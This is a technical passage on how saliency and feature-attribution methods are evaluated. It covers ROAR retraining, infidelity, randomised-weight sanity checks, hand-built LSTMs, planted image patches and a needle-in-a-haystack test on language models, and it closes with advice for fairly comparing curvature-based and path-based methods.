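One test of retraining used synthetic data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. When features were removed in that order, the retrained model's accuracy stayed flat until all 12 were gone. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good.

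On ImageNet and two other image datasets, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (which blocks negative gradients at each ReLU) all did worse than random rankings at every level of removal. SmoothGrad didn't help, but SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradient of each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, both did far better than random. Squaring a single map raised the three basic methods only slightly above random.

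Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels on three datasets, then repeated the tests keeping the top pixels instead of removing them. This produced 540 modified datasets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for eight methods and used the small CIFAR-10 images because ImageNet would have taken too long.

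ROAR can also give a faithful map a poor score. If a bird's beak and its wings each identify the species and the original network uses only the beak, a faithful map highlights the beak. ROAR then removes the beak and trains a new network, which can learn to use the wings, so accuracy barely changes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a good ranking can score poorly when features are redundant. Redundancy may be one reason why *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports no change in accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients were removed.

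*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a network retrained on images with pixels removed can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if an attribution map traces a bird exactly, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the network can use that shape to recognize the bird.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that blurring a map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and its score on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the problem with holes, in 78 of 81. This is a problem because blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network.

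They prove that this can happen with two pixels. Suppose each pixel is randomly 0 or 1 and the label always equals the first. A map that marks the second pixel as important gets a poor score, because the first pixel still gives the label after the second is removed. If a processing step makes every map mark the first pixel, the score becomes perfect, even though the map is the same for every model.

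The shape of the removed area explains much of the effect. Song and colleagues tested two ways of removing pixels from a dataset of bird species, neither of which used the network. When they removed a random half of the pixels, the retrained network still reached 71% accuracy, but when they removed one random rectangle of the same total area, accuracy fell to 28%. Across the unblurred methods, a simple measure of the removed pixels' scatter explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

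This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while other methods removed scattered pixels. Deletion tests without retraining may have a similar bias, which would favor methods such as H-Sets that score pixels in groups.

### Infidelity

Deletion and ROAR ignore the sizes of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses them to predict changes in the output:

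infidelity = average of (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Infidelity compares the predicted fall in a model's output with the true fall when a random change I is subtracted from the input x, and lower values are better. The predicted fall is I·φ, where φ contains one score per unit of change for each feature, and the true fall is f(x) − f(x − I).

The result depends on which changes the user chooses, as the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows:

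| Features set to zero | True fall | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Gradient and Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the test removes one feature at a time, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and Integrated Gradients has 0.25. If it always removes both features, the gradient has an infidelity of 1 and Integrated Gradients has 0. The Hessian makes every prediction exact, but only by adding a term for the pair of features, which a list of single-feature scores cannot include.

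When infidelity is measured by adding Gaussian noise to the input, SmoothGrad with the same noise width always scores best, because its attributions are the slopes of the linear function that best fits the output changes. Torop and colleagues tested SmoothHess with a similar measure that allows a quadratic prediction. Unlike standard infidelity, their measure can therefore show what curvature adds.

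Song and colleagues expect the problems they found in ROAR to extend to infidelity, because it also scores an attribution map using a model's output on altered inputs.

### Randomised weights

A cheaper check comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on random labels. A map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. The plain gradient passes these checks, but guided backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients do not, according to a summary by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*

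Binder and colleagues questioned the check in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), and Hedström and colleagues tried to repair it a year later. One difficulty is that the result depends on how the test compares two maps. For a white digit on black, gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights, so the maps can look alike even if every gradient has changed.

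A method can also pass the check without being useful. Random noise would pass, since no two of its maps match. The check can therefore rule out some methods, but it can't rank the ones that pass.

### Networks built by hand

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) uses networks whose weights were all set by hand, so that what they rely on is known. These networks, called LSTMs, read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. In one task, the network must decide whether a string contains an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it, or one of three other pairs. In "accb", only the "a" and the "b" matter.

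One version of the network keeps counts in its memory. Each symbol passes through tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. A setting u controls how far tanh saturates, and Hao raised it from 0.6 to 64. By u = 8, gradient times input scored every symbol zero, while Integrated Gradients still gave nonzero scores at u = 64.

Hao didn't test a second-order method, but a single unit, tanh(ux), shows what to expect from one. The table gives estimates of how much the output falls as x goes from 1 to 0. The methods in the last two columns use about the same amount of computation, and Integrated Gradients takes its two gradients at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75.

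| u | True fall | Gradient | Gradient and second derivative | Integrated Gradients, two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.537 | 0.427 | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.141 | 0.414 | 0.967 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.860 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.000004 | 0.00003 | 0.283 |

As with softplus, the second derivative helps only before the unit saturates. Integrated Gradients is closer in every row, though at u = 8 it needs more than two points.

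Integrated Gradients also failed some of Hao's tests. It gave every symbol a score of zero on a network that predicts which bracket should close next. Completeness rules out all-zero scores if the output differs from its value at the baseline, so the likely cause is numerical error. The network's constants are so large that its output probably switches between two of the sampled points.

Hao also found that Integrated Gradients produced different maps at u = 8, 16 and 64, although the networks give almost identical outputs for every string. Hao takes this as a sign that implementation invariance means little in practice, but the path passes through fractional inputs, where these networks are quite different. A tenth of the way along the path, tanh(ux) is 0.66 for u = 8 and almost exactly 1 for u = 64. A path method can therefore depend on how a network behaves at inputs that don't correspond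 to any real string.

To compare the methods numerically, Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring symbol until no target pair was left. The table shows the average share of the string removed, where lower is better. The second network solves the same task by moving between a fixed set of states instead of counting.

| Method | Counting network | State-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
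| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

This removal test doesn't create strange inputs, because a string with a letter missing is still a valid string. Both networks classify every string correctly, but Integrated Gradients came close to the best possible result on one and was little better than random on the other. A user of a trained network wouldn't know which kind they had.

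### Planted and redundant image features

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, designed inputs for an already trained image classifier. They placed two patches on a background of noise and adjusted the patches' pixels by gradient descent. One patch raised the score of a chosen class. The other, the null patch, raised the score of a different class but left the chosen class's score unchanged, whether or not the first patch was present.

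Khakzar and colleagues measured how much of the credit for the first class went to the null patch over 1,000 such pictures. The ideal score is 0. The plain gradient scored 0.835 and Integrated Gradients 0.534. Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network, scored 0.135, and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, scored 0.047. The paper describes the measure as a share of all credit, but one method scored 1.03, and a share can't exceed 1 if the attribution scores are positive.

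A high figure isn't always a mistake. Removing the whole null patch doesn't change the class score, but slightly changing some of its pixels might, and saliency measures that sensitivity. A high figure is more of a concern for anyone who reads a gradient map as a list of contributions to the score.

In another test, either of two patches could produce the full class score by itself. Khakzar and colleagues wanted both to receive equal credit, so they measured the correlation between the two patches' attribution scores. It was 0.212 for Integrated Gradients, 0.310 for the gradient and 0.703 for guided backpropagation. They warn that a method can do well on this test by highlighting everything, and guided backpropagation also gave the null patch a lot of credit (0.704). Requiring equal credit is also a choice, since removing either patch alone doesn't change the class score.

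Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each picture has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern with no information. Networks trained on these pictures were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

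When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the gradient highlighted only the digit. They conclude that the gradient marks places where a digit appears in other pictures, and call this feature leakage. They also prove that leakage occurs for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. If the signal can appear in any of five positions, the gradient is equally large at all five, even though each picture has the signal in only one.

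In the simplest version of that dataset, the other four positions contain zeros, so gradient times input, or Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, would assign them zero attribution. The theorem therefore shows that sensitivity differs from contribution, but it doesn't show that all gradient-based methods fail. BlockMNIST also can't distinguish every curvature method from the gradient. It has only two classes, so for a ReLU network, CASO without its sparsity penalty gives the same map as the gradient of the loss.

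The gradient maps of networks trained to resist adversarial edits highlighted only the digit. How a network is trained can therefore affect its gradient map as much as the choice of attribution method does.

### A needle in a haystack

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested attribution methods on language models by hiding one useful sentence in a long irrelevant text. The sentence gives the password to an invented place, "Hagazin", and the prompt ends by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured the hit ratio, which is the share of all credit that falls on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question.

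Zhang and colleagues presented this test at NeurIPS 2025 with results for seven existing methods, none of which used a path or second derivatives. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B. AtMan reduces the attention to a token and records the effect, and AT2 fits a linear model to attention weights. Zhang and colleagues' own method, ABO, searches for small changes in attention that make the answer more likely.

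| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relative to equal credit, 1,000 tokens | Relative to equal credit, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Gradient length | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 5.6 | 10.0 |

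Every hit ratio fell as the text got longer, partly because the number of irrelevant tokens grew while the number of relevant ones stayed at about 75. If a method gave each irrelevant token one hundredth of the credit of a relevant one, its hit ratio would still fall from 89% to 66%. The fall therefore does not by itself show that attribution gets worse with length, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. The last two columns adjust for length by dividing each hit ratio by the equal-credit result. On that measure, AT2 and ABO improved with length, while gradient times input ended up worse than equal credit.

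The test also assumes that the irrelevant text has no influence on the answer. That is plausible, but such text could still affect the answer's probability, and Zhang and colleagues don't report removing it to check. Part of ABO's lead also comes from how the test is scored, because ABO penalises spreading credit over many tokens and the hit ratio rewards concentrating it.

They added a removal test that doesn't have this problem. It deletes the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and checks whether a model can still answer questions about the documents. With 95% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly when the tokens were ranked by ABO, 36.2% when they were ranked by AT2 and 9.8% when they were ranked by gradient times input.

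### Comparing curvature with path methods

The 2026 comparisons described earlier that include second-order methods, such as those for HETA, H-Sets and the patching correction, come from papers that introduce one of the competitors. They also leave open whether the tests could detect a difference. For some functions, no test can. With d for the change from baseline to input and H for the Hessian at the input, a second-order score for feature i is

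dᵢ · (gradientᵢ − ½(Hd)ᵢ)

For any quadratic function, this equals the Integrated Gradients score, because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path from baseline to input. The two methods can differ only where the curvature changes along that path, as it does when a unit saturates.

A useful test therefore needs saturated inputs and a measure that is affected by the difference between the methods. Deletion can detect a difference only if the methods rank the features in a different order. On images where the order is the same, the methods tie, however different their scores are. For tanh(8x₁) + 0.1x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the second-order score ranks x₂ first and Integrated Gradients ranks x₁ first. Their deletion scores are 0.5 and 0.05 respectively, and lower is better, so Integrated Gradients does better. Hao's counting network is well suited to this comparison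 because u controls the saturation and the correct symbols are known.

Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to different choices of baseline, path and other settings. To find out whether curvature helps, a comparison has to keep the other choices the same:

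- **Target.** All methods should explain the same number. Switching from log-probability to the logit margin can remove a plateau, and a second-order method shouldn't get credit for that.
- **Baseline and replacement value.** Methods that need a baseline should share one, and the test should use several replacement values, since a single value favours methods whose baseline matches it.
- **Compute.** A Hessian–vector product takes about as long as two gradients, so five curvature steps should compete with ten gradients along a path.
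- **Processing.** If one map is blurred, squared or grouped into regions, the others should be too, because ROAR rewards those steps even when they add nothing about the model.

Zhang and Wang's patching study came closest of the earlier comparisons to matching compute across methods. In the H-Sets study, Integrated Gradients could have averaged its scores over dozens of baselines in the time H-Sets took.
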